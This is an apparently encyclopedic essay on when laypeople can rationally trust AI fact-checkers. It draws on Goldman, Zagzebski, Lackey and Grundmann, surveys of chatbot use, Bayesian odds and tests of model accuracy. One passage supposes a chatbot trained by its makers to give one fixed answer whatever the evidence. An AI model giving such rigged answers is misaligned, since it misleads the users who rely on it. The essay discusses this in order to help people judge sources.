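# When it is rational for a layperson to defer to an AI fact-checker

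## The layperson's problem and the machines people now ask

An AI fact-checker is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that people ask whether a claim is true. People tend to ask about things they cannot check from their own knowledge, such as a drug's side effects, a statistic in a politician's speech, or a video from a war. Whether it is rational to believe the answer depends partly on how often such systems are right, which researchers have begun to measure. It also depends on how a person who knows little about a subject can have good reason to trust someone who seems to know a lot, a question philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

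Suppose someone with no medical training reads a post claiming that a common heartburn tablet, which they take, damages memory. They paste the post into a chatbot and ask, "is this true?" Within seconds the chatbot answers that the claim is false and adds three fluent paragraphs about observational studies, dosage and confounding (a drug can look harmful only because the people who take it were less healthy to begin with). The user cannot tell whether the paragraphs are right, and anyone who could would hardly have needed to ask. The user has to decide whether to defer, that is, to believe a claim, or become more confident of it, on the word of a source.

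### The machines and their users

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are the simplest kind of AI fact-checker. On the social network X, users can tag a bot, most famously Grok, beneath a post and get a public reply. Researchers have built "debunkers", chatbots designed only to argue against a false belief. Some AI systems write notes for Community Notes, the X program in which volunteers draft corrections to posts and other volunteers rate the drafts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI-written notes on Community Notes for three months and found that raters of different political views scored them higher than notes by humans.

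About half of U.S. adults now use chatbots. Only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections when the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults that October, as Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. Of that group, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey. Health questions are more common. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and a third of those users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is. Among chatbot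 users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. That gap could mean that users have learned from experience that the answers are good, or just that more trusting people are more likely to use chatbots.

Requests on X are public, so researchers can count them. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots there, or more than 1.5 million English-language requests in eight months of 2025. The accuracy of the answers varies. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists confident Grok errors about the Bondi Beach attack and U.S. strikes on Iran and advises against relying on it for breaking news, but grants that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed some manipulated images from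 the 2026 Middle East conflict but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. A user who sees a single reply cannot easily tell whether it is accurate.

### The novice–expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its best-known modern form. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the field, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one expert over the other. Scientists are better placed to judge each other, because a chemist can check another chemist's claims against what she already believes about chemistry.

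Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. The hope is that a novice can assess experts in a similar way, though their claim to be believed rests on knowledge rather than on having seen an event.

On Goldman's definition, an expert has many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that particular language models can meet this definition in particular domains. A model that is an expert in organic chemistry may be hopeless at combinatorics, and a competing model may be hopeless at both. Grundmann, in his chapter *Experts*, also requires that experts have more evidence than most people and reason from it better. He imagines Max, who knows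 no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who immediately gives him any answer he needs. Max's beliefs about mathematics are therefore nearly always true, but he is not a mathematician.

DuVall thinks language models can pass this stricter test too. The heartburn patient can leave the matter open. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true would do well to ask Max, expert or not, if they had some reason to think Max's answers are nearly always right.

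### Blind trust, and the right to believe what one is told

Some philosophers have doubted that a layperson can ever have such a reason. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. As Almassi (2007) recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig starts from the observation that he believes many things without evidence, because the world is too vast and time too short for him to collect it. The layperson usually lacks the expert's premises, cannot judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know what objections other experts would raise. Hardwig did not mean this as scepticism, and held that people can still get knowledge from experts. Goldman replies that if "blind" means the layperson has no rational justification for the trust, the view is a form of scepticism after all.

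Goldman responds by separating two sets of reasons. The layperson mostly lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion, but may still have reasons to think that *the expert has good reasons*, or better ones than a rival has. The heartburn patient knows nothing about confounding but could learn that pharmacologists had checked this chatbot's answers about drugs and found few mistakes. That is evidence, though of a different kind from the pharmacologists' own. Almassi agrees with Hardwig about how deeply people depend on experts, but also rejects the idea that those who do so have no evidence.

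Tyler Burge and Richard Foley require very little of the hearer. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, people may accept anything intelligible that someone presents to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. They need no experience of how reliable speakers are. Foley holds that other people's opinions have "fundamental authority", meaning that it is reasonable to let them influence us even when we have no special information about their reliability. Goldman suspects that both hold these views because they despair of basing trust on experience, since nobody seems to have checked enough testimony in person to infer that testimony is generally reliable. He is less sure that this is hopeless, because small children mostly hear adults talk about things they can both see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and may learn early that speakers tend to know what they are talking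 about.

Goldman does not try to settle that dispute, because on either view what the hearer learns about the speaker can strengthen or destroy the hearer's right to believe what is said. If a passer-by states a sophisticated theorem, you have much more reason to believe it when the passer-by is a mathematics professor you know than when it is a nine-year-old child. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car, you may well be entitled to believe them, but you lose that entitlement if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

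A chatbot that answers from its training data alone could not have learned about something that happened this morning, however confident its reply sounds. A user who notices that the chatbot ran no web search has a reason to doubt its answer about such an event.

It is less clear whether the default right extends to machines. Burge's principle, read literally, covers any intelligible thing presented as true, which a chatbot's answer seems to be. Foley's version rests partly, as Goldman notes, on the similarity of other people to oneself, which is a weak basis for trusting a language model. DuVall concludes that language models fail as ordinary testifiers on each of the main theories of testimony, though they can qualify as credible experts. The dispute matters less for the heartburn patient than it might appear, because somebody also presented the post as true. If the default right covers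 both the post and the chatbot's answer, it cancels out when they disagree, and the patient, like Goldman's novice, needs evidence about the sources.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman divides an expert's statements into two classes. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot tell whether they are true, either because the novice does not understand the words or because the novice understands them but has no means of judging the claim. *Exoteric* statements are ones the novice can judge. The chatbot's statement that "the studies did not adjust for prior illness" is esoteric for the patient. "The drug regulator published a review of this in March" is exoteric, since anyone can look for the review.

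Many replies offer little evidence that a layperson can assess. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for verification that X users addressed to Grok in January and February 2026. Of the answers they recovered for their final sample, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest stated a verdict without support.

A statement can also move from one class to the other. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can tell today whether that is right, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check on the day by looking up. Similarly, a car owner who cannot work out which part to replace can still see that the engine runs after the repair. So a layperson can sometimes verify that a source was right about something the layperson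 could not check when the source spoke, without learning any astronomy or mechanics.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts:

1. Arguments: a novice who cannot judge the evidence can still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered.
2. Agreement: further experts may side with one of the two.
3. Appraisal by other experts: people who know the field may vouch for one of them, and degrees and professional licences are standing forms of such vouching.
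4. Interests and biases: one of them may have a reason to lie, or a stake that bends an honest opinion.
5. Track record: one of them may have been right more often on questions whose answers are now known.

Goldman thought a track record might be the novice's best source of evidence, and it is also the source that carries over most easily to machines. If anything, a chatbot's record is easier to check, since a researcher can test it on a thousand settled claims in an afternoon. Appraisal by experts carries over less well. A chatbot has no equivalent of a doctor's degree, so specialists have to inspect its answers, and DuVall warns that their approval is too easy to earn, because a magic 8-ball on a lucky run would get it too.

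DuVall counts it in a model's favour that its vast training data will usually lead it to side with a field's consensus. Goldman's discussion of agreement suggests caution here. A guru's disciples all agree with the guru, so a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from polling them. A model that repeats what it absorbed from a field's writings may likewise add nothing to them. A layperson checking for conflicts of interest also has to consider the company that built the chatbot, which has interests and can train it toward a position. The chatbot itself has no investments to protect, but it can inherit biases from its training data.

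The test of judging experts by their arguments needs the most changing for chatbots. Goldman already distrusted quickness and polish in a human debater, since a well-coached witness has both. DuVall points out that these qualities are almost useless as evidence in a chatbot, because it will reply promptly to nearly any objection, whether or not a good reply exists.

Goldman's novice compares two experts, but a chatbot user often has only one verdict and wants to know whether it is good enough. DuVall therefore turns Goldman's comparative test into an absolute one. DuVall assembles eleven marks of a credible expert from several philosophers, finds that a language model can in principle have eight of them, and holds that even one would make an expert minimally credible. That may be right by definition, but the heartburn patient still can't tell from it how strongly to believe the verdict.

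### How far one verdict should move a belief

Probability theory gives a way to say how strongly, and Goldman uses it himself when discussing agreement among experts. It takes two numbers. The *prior* is how probable the claim is before the user hears the verdict. The *likelihood ratio* measures the weight of the verdict as evidence: how much more probable that verdict is if it is correct than if it is wrong. With the prior written as odds, the rule is a multiplication:

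odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

If a hypothetical AI gives the right verdict on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, it is nine times as likely to answer "true" when a claim is true as when it is false. This likelihood ratio of 9 means that a user who started at even odds should move to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%, after a "true" verdict. Out of 100 claims, half of them true, the AI will answer "true" to 45 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones, so 45 of its 50 "true" verdicts are right. Because the AI is equally accurate on true and false claims, a "false" verdict is equally strong evidence against a claim.

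The 90% matches the AI's accuracy only because the odds started out even. With different starting odds, the same AI's verdict would lead to a different figure. Suppose the patient's own doctor had already warned that the tablet affects memory, and the patient reasonably put the odds at 9 to 1 that the post was true. The chatbot's "false" would then bring the odds down to even. If a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, as a rumour of a celebrity's death might, a "true" verdict raises that to about 8%.

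A fact-checker's accuracy on both true and false claims matters. An AI that answered "true" to everything would be right on 100% of true claims, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its verdict should not change anyone's confidence in a claim.

Even odds are a realistic starting point for the average post that people question on X. Wack and Warren found that, of 19,042 questioned posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Using Grok's verdicts to set a prior for judging an AI's verdicts is circular, but this has little effect here. If Grok were as accurate as the invented AI, a 51.4% share of "true" verdicts would mean that about 51.8% of the posts were true. When Wack and Warren instead used the judgements of a second system, Perplexity, as their reference on a sample of the requests, the estimate was 50.2%. Errors mostly in one direction would shift the estimate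 further, and the estimate excludes the fifth of answered posts that Grok rated as mixed.

An average over thousands of posts is only a default starting point for judging any one of them. The patient with the worried doctor had a reason to start somewhere else, and the calculation included that reason. Some philosophers would object that a real authority's word should replace a layperson's own reasons, a view they call preemption. They would leave the doctor's warning out of the calculation once the patient has taken it as a reason of their own.

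## Replacing your own judgement or adding to it

The patient whose doctor had warned about the tablet combined that warning with the chatbot's verdict of "false". The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who defends preemption, would ask why the patient combined the two if the chatbot is a real authority. On the rival *total evidence view*, an authority's verdict is one more reason, possibly a very weighty one, to weigh with the reasons you already had.

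### Following a better judge

Zagzebski took the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz, who used it to explain political authority. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) retells her example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law does not weigh it against being in a hurry or the price of a ticket. The driver still knows about the hurry but leaves it out of the decision. Likewise, someone who defers preemptively remembers their old reasons but does not use them.

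*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) offers two justifications for such deference. The first is that you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out yourself. The second is that you judge that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive your own later reflection. Neither justification requires the authority to be a person. Baril, reviewing Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, notes that thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in this sense.

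The main argument for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose a source is right more often than you are, and you form your own opinion first, then give the source's view some extra weight. You make mistakes at the source's rate when the extra weight leads you to adopt its view, but at your own, higher rate when you still keep your own opinion. Raz concludes that you match the source's accuracy only if you follow it every time.

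Some numbers make this easier to see. Say you can judge claims of a certain kind correctly 60% of the time, the invented AI is right 90% of the time, and your errors have nothing to do with its errors. Out of 100 claims:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 54 | 6 |
| You wrong | 36 | 4 |

You and the AI disagree about 42 claims, and the AI is right about 36 of them (roughly 86%). If you always follow the AI, you are right 90 times, but that falls to 80 if you go with your own judgement in a third of the disagreements, with no particular skill at choosing which.

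Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Lackey reports that rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green about three-quarters of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

One of Lackey's replies is that the argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that you should always side with the authority. You could do that and still count your own reasons, as long as the authority's word always outweighs them. Your opinion would then never change which side you take, but it should still affect how confident you are. In the table, you and the AI agree about 58 claims, and 54 of those verdicts (93%) are correct. When you disagree, the AI is right 86% of the time. If you ignore your own opinion, you have to be 90% confident in both situations, which is a little too low when you agree and a little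 too high when you disagree. The odds rule gives the same result. Your opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60 against 40), so if you start from even odds, the odds that the AI's verdict is correct are 13.5 to 1 when you agree and 6 to 1 when you disagree.

Lackey also denies that you should always follow the authority. It would be better to follow it except when you know it is wrong. Your 60% is only an average. Perhaps one claim in ten is about something you have seen for yourself, such as whether a bridge on your street is closed, and you are right about those 99% of the time. If you trust yourself on those claims and the AI on the rest, you will be right about 91 times in 100.

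Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, objects that a layperson can seldom know that an authority is wrong, and that feeling certain is a poor substitute for knowing. If you are right on only 80% of the claims you feel sure about, trusting yourself on them brings the total down to 89. The policy helps only if you are right more often than the AI on the claims you feel sure about. That is probably true for claims about closed bridges but probably false for claims about the side effects of drugs, and psychologists have found that people who are bad at a task often fail to notice.

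The philosopher Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, found a different gap in Raz's argument. Raz was thinking of choices such as whether to sell a share, where you must do one thing or the other, but with beliefs you can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that you do best to follow it then as well, though she grants that someone who hates error more than they love truth should suspend judgement more often. In the table, suspending judgement whenever you disagree with the AI avoids 6 false beliefs but gives up 36 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good.

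### When your reasons count for nothing

The track-record argument does not show that your own reasons stop counting, but a different argument in Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, developed with Jan Constantin, is meant to. It relies on *undercutting defeaters*, which are reasons to think that some of your evidence does not support what it seemed to support. For example, you see widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but that is no longer evidence of their colour.

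Grundmann thinks that an expert's judgement does the same to a layperson's reasons. Sara, a pupil, learns from her teacher that, according to Einstein, it is not simply true or false that two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and presumably took it into account with far more skill than Sara has. If she adds it to his verdict, she counts it twice and ends up with a different degree of confidence from his. She has every reason to think that his is better.

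On this account, preemption holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that they have evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is judging outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable answer. It also covers only reasons that belong to the expert's field. A layperson may still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what they know about the opinions of other experts. So on Grundmann's formulation the patient may still be able to count the doctor's warning, because it is evidence of what another expert thinks, while on Zagzebski's it would drop out along with the patient's other reasons. Even the views of other laypeople can count. Grundmann imagines 1,000 of them, each only slightly better than a coin toss at mental arithmetic, who work independently and all get the same answer. Their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each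 of them is right 51% of the time, 55 would be enough.

The table assumed that your errors and the AI's were independent, which Grundmann in effect denies. Suppose instead that you agree with the AI on 62.5% of claims, and that it is right on 90% of those and also on 90% of the rest. You are still right 60% of the time overall, but your opinion adds nothing once you have heard the AI's, because the AI is no more likely to be right when you agree with it. This is roughly what happens if you have read a few of the articles that the AI learned from and understood them less well. Your own accuracy is 60% in both cases, so you can't tell which case you are in without considering where your opinion came from. If it came from a newspaper article about heartburn tablets, preemption is nearly right, but if it came from something only you have seen, the total evidence view is nearly right.

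Chatbot users have evidence of their own more often than Grundmann's pupil does. A doctor asks when the memory trouble started and what else the patient takes, but a chatbot may have only the post that the patient pasted in.

### Authorities who lie, and followers left with nothing

Critics of preemption often point to absurd advice. Zagzebski's own example is a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you can then stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey asks how the advice could strike you as absurd unless you weighed it against everything else you know about pills, which preemption forbids.

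Grundmann agrees that the advice can still *seem* absurd, because you still have the preempted reasons in mind, just as the widgets still look red. But on Grundmann's view, you may not use those reasons to reject it. You need some other reason, and you usually have one, because you would have heard about it if doctors prescribed pills in such numbers. Grundmann grants that in an isolated community with no news of medicine elsewhere, it could be rational to believe the physician. That is hard to accept, but some expert claims that sound absurd are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, yet about 85% of people don't switch.

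A dishonest expert is a harder case. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises this problem for both the original and the modified versions of preemption. One of her examples, as Hexsel recounts it, is a gynaecologist who used his medical standing to assault patients over thirty years. Suppose such a doctor tells a worried patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Whether it is standard is a medical question. If his word preempts her medical reasons, she seems to have no reason left to doubt him, and preemption would require her to believe a man who is assaulting her.

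Hexsel replies that she can reason, "he would say that anyway." An honest doctor and a predator would both call the procedure standard, so his assurance is no evidence of which he is. In the odds rule, it has a likelihood ratio of 1. She can see this without knowing any medicine, because it takes only ordinary knowledge of how liars behave, which is not preempted. Constantin and Grundmann's version allows this because it never screens off evidence about the source itself. For example, if you learn that your colleague was lying about the red lamp, the look of the widgets counts as evidence again.

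The reply works only for someone who already has some reason to be suspicious. An honest doctor would also say that a standard procedure is standard, and patients can't treat every doctor as a possible predator. The suspicion is likely to come from the patient's own sense that something about the examination is wrong. A strict follower of preemption has to explain why the patient may use that sense before the doctor speaks but not after. On the total evidence view, she may use it at both times, so the problem doesn't arise.

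The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose makers trained it to give one answer on a topic whatever the evidence. It would give that answer even if the answer were false, so the answer is no reason for anyone to change their mind. But a user who has put aside everything else they know about the topic is unlikely to notice that the chatbot's answer is fixed.

Preemption can also do harm when the authority is honest and right. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger argues that the problem is worst when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. It seems perverse that someone who has worked out the right answer should have to stop relying on their own reasons as soon as an expert confirms it. Dormandy, in *Epistemic Authority* (2017), adds that a person who has good reasons for a belief but does not use them loses the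 justification those reasons would have given. Lackey worries that someone who relies on one source for years and then finds it untrustworthy may have nothing to fall back on, because they never kept track of the other evidence.

Grundmann answers that it is safer to rely on the expert even when the two agree, since the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. He adds that if you follow an expert now, you can still learn to work through the reasons yourself later. This seems right as far as belief goes, but Lackey worries about what people will do, and someone who always has an answer available may never learn to work through the reasons.

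### Lange's rule for AI

Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they weigh an expert witness's testimony along with the other evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this view to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems that reliably do better than their users in some field. AI preemptionism is the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. Lange grants that this view is appealing because narrow systems can be very accurate and do not get tired, but he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger when the authority is a machine.

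Users who have seen an AI succeed many times may wrongly assume that it has already considered their own reasons. AI systems can also shape what people read in ways that are hard to see, and Lange says that they show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that would make users question a human. Chatbots do hedge, though their hedges may not be reliable. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output is left with no reasoning, but this concern applies more to a system that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which gives reasons at length.

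Lange's own rule is that a user should defer to an artificial authority by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of four conditions holds:

1. The claim lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

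Lange does not test whether ordinary users can tell when these conditions hold, and the conditions differ considerably for a layperson using a chatbot.

The validation condition is easy to apply to a tool that reads chest scans, because someone tested it on chest scans. A general chatbot will answer questions about anything, and the style of its answers doesn't show where its competence ends. The heartburn patient could look for a published test of this chatbot on questions about drugs. If there isn't one, the claim lies outside any validated field, and under Lange's rule the patient should not defer. Applied strictly, the rule excludes deference on most of what people ask.

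One user checking a handful of answers will rarely detect bias or recurring errors, because these are patterns across many answers. To detect them, someone has to collect many answers to questions whose correct answers are already known. A layperson can find such a study and read its headline figure, but in most cases could not have done the study alone.

Disagreement is much easier to notice, because the patient knows what the doctor said. But judging whether the doctor is *comparably reliable* raises the novice–expert problem again. Suppose the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, like the AI, their verdicts cancel out and the odds return to where they began. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, the odds that the AI is correct fall only from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. Lange's rule has no clear way to express that second result,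 since it either grants deference or suspends it. This is odd for a total evidence view, which should allow for degrees.

The patient can best judge the last condition because they know what they typed. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing information and asking again. But laypeople will sometimes overrate their own evidence. "My memory has been worse since I started the tablet" is certainly new to the chatbot. It is some evidence about this patient, but very weak evidence for the post's claim that the tablet damages memory in general. And if a layperson's evidence is an article that anyone can read, the AI's training fairly likely already covered it or others like it.

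Lange's rule is fairly similar to Grundmann's version of preemption. Under both, the layperson follows the source by default, with exceptions for claims outside its field, the opinions of other experts, and evidence it has not seen. They differ on ordinary reasons that the source has probably already considered. Grundmann gives these no weight, while Lange says they contribute but does not specify how in his rule. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions of preemption cannot explain how laypeople and authorities could rationally continue to disagree.

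Lange admits that few current AI systems qualify as artificial authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when they should withhold deference. Medical imaging tools with proper clinical validation come closest. But the odds rule also works for weak sources, so a chatbot that falls well short of being an authority can still shift the patient's belief a little.

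### Testimony or a reading from an instrument

All these views were developed for human experts, who either mean what they say or lie. Most philosophers define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current AI systems have no intentions, which would mean that they cannot, strictly speaking, testify. The chatbot's verdict of "false" would then be more like a thermometer reading than testimony.

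According to Bell, Rico Hauswald's solution is to redefine an epistemic authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should believe it. Such an authority need not have beliefs or speak. Bell objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings indicate its age very reliably, so they would be an epistemic authority on it.

Bell would rather leave the definitions alone and reason about an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, the way scientists use a model. Borrowing from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, he sets conditions on when this is safe. The human and the AI must share some observable features, those features must produce or justify the conclusion in the human case, and no known difference between human and AI may break the connection between the features and the conclusion. An expert's track record, for example, is a reason to trust her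 because it shows how likely she is to be right, whether or not she has intentions, so the same record is also a reason to trust an AI. Other reasons don't carry over, such as believing a doctor partly because she would suffer for a careless mistake. Bell lists that kind of vulnerability among the human features with no counterpart in AI.

Bell concedes that his method helps little with questions about how a model's training affects its answers, where the comparison with humans no longer holds. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that AI may be a new kind of case, one that can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert".

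The choice between preemption and total evidence depends surprisingly little on whether an AI fact-checker is an instrument. Raz's argument needs only a source with a better record than yours, and tree rings can be such a source. Grundmann's seems to need more, since it supposes that the expert has considered the layperson's evidence, which an instrument can't do. But his argument relies on the verdict already reflecting that evidence, and this could be true of a model trained on the articles that the patient has read, whether or not its training counts as "considering" them.

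The answer matters more for sincerity. On Zagzebski's account, taking a person's word for something requires trusting that they are sincere as well as accurate, while a thermometer only has to be accurate. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it cannot misreport them, and it is a mistake to ask whether it is being honest with you. The patient still has a reason to ask about the company behind it, much as a customer might want to know who last adjusted a shop's scales.

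## Checking the AI's record

A layperson can check a chatbot by asking it questions to which they already have the answer or soon will. They do not need to know how the chatbot works, just as a customer can test a shop's scales with a one-kilogram bag of sugar without knowing how scales work. Goldman had faith in track records but thought that novices would only occasionally be able to get one. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right before. Chatbot users are better off because they can keep testing the chatbot for as long as they like.

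### Building a record at home

Many claims that a layperson cannot judge today can be checked by anyone within a week or two, much sooner than Goldman's eclipse, which is due in 2130. For example, someone posts that a burst water main caused last night's power cut, or that unemployment fell last month, and a few days later the electricity company or the statistics office publishes the answer. A user who asked the chatbot straight away and wrote down its verdict can then check whether it was right. Forecasts can also be checked later, but predicting a football result is a different skill from checking whether something is true.

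Users can also test a chatbot with questions they can already answer. A beekeeper can ask it about bees, but this reveals little about its answers on heartburn tablets, since a model can be excellent in one field and poor in another. The patient would do better to test it on the tablets themselves. The leaflet in the box gives the dose and the usual side effects, and a pharmacist can confirm whether the tablet is available without a prescription, so the patient can check the chatbot's answers on these points without medical training.

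About half of the test claims should be true, because a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score on a list of hoaxes. The user can easily make a matching false claim by changing a detail in a true one, such as the dose. The user should choose the claims before seeing any answers, ask about each in a new conversation, and word the question neutrally. They should also write down every verdict, including "mixed" and "unsure", because one striking error is easier to remember than twenty routine correct answers.

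Goldman is most impressed by experts who succeed where there are a huge number of possible answers, because such success is hard to attribute to guessing. Examples include a doctor who picks the one medicine among tens of thousands that will help, and the scientists who worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. But anyone can guess a true-or-false verdict correctly half the time, so a chatbot's record must include many verdicts before it is good evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

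### How much ten right answers prove

Suppose the chatbot gets ten test claims out of ten. If its real error rate is *e*, the chance of this is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself ten times. For the invented AI, which is wrong 10% of the time, that comes to 35%, so a perfect ten would be nothing special. To find the worst AI that could still plausibly have produced a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the error rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. For *n* questions:

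highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Once *n* is above 20 or so, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that the invented AI would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | less than 0.01% |

A single mistake in ten questions raises the highest plausible rate from 26% to 39%.

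These rates are upper limits, and the best estimate is lower. Someone who initially thought every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after ten right answers, estimate a one-in-twelve chance (about 8%) that the chatbot will get the next one wrong. Someone who has seen published tests of similar chatbots should start from those results instead.

The likelihood ratio depends separately on accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false claims, so a ten-question test split evenly has only five questions for each. At the ceiling for five questions, the chatbot would be right on only 55% of true claims and wrong on 45% of false ones. Its "true" verdict would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which is very weak evidence. With 30 true and 30 false claims and no mistakes, the ratio at the ceiling is a little above 9, about the same as the invented AI's. But the invented AI would answer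 all 60 questions correctly only about once in 550 attempts. More typically it would make six mistakes, and the user could then rule out only error rates above about 19%. Few people will put 60 test questions to a chatbot, so most have to rely on tests run by others.

### Settling on a favourite too early

People who try several chatbots and keep the one that scores best can also overestimate its accuracy. If five chatbots are each right 75% of the time, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them gets all ten questions right on a ten-question test. A user who picks that one will think it is much more accurate than it is.

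Early luck can do lasting damage even when everyone's record is public, as Huang shows with a computer simulation in *Track Records*. The scientists in it try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each of 100 rounds, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, some more erratically than others. Each then looks at how well their colleagues have predicted the tosses so far, and mixes their own opinion with the average opinion of those with the best records. The group ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other's opinions, and the scientists whom others consulted most were much less likely to be the accurate ones.

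Huang's explanation is that some scientists have good records in the first rounds by luck. The others move towards those scientists' opinions, and once everyone thinks much the same, the records can no longer show who is better. Accuracy improved a great deal when the scientists waited until round 51 before consulting anyone, and modestly when half of them chose their advisers at random.

Huang's scientists all toss coins of their own, so none of them is a complete novice, and the results apply only indirectly to a layperson. Gerhard Schurz, who does model complete novices, recommends imitating whichever source has done best so far. Still, something like Huang's convergence can happen to one person with one chatbot. A user impressed by a few early answers starts to believe the chatbot. When they later test it on "things they know", some of those things came from the chatbot, so it will get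 them right. Test claims should therefore come from somewhere else, such as the leaflet or the statistics office.

### Old claims and this morning's news

Most of the claims on which a layperson can check an AI's answers are easy or old, and many people have already written about them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) show how much that matters. They gave 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

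DeVerna and colleagues scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Each of the six ratings gets a score that combines the share of claims with that rating that the model identified and the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct. The final score is the average of the six. A model that rated every claim "False" could not score above 0.17, however many of the claims were false.

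Without outside sources, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, gives 0.27 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model used in the setup that later scored highest. Models that reason step by step before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models those closest to each claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

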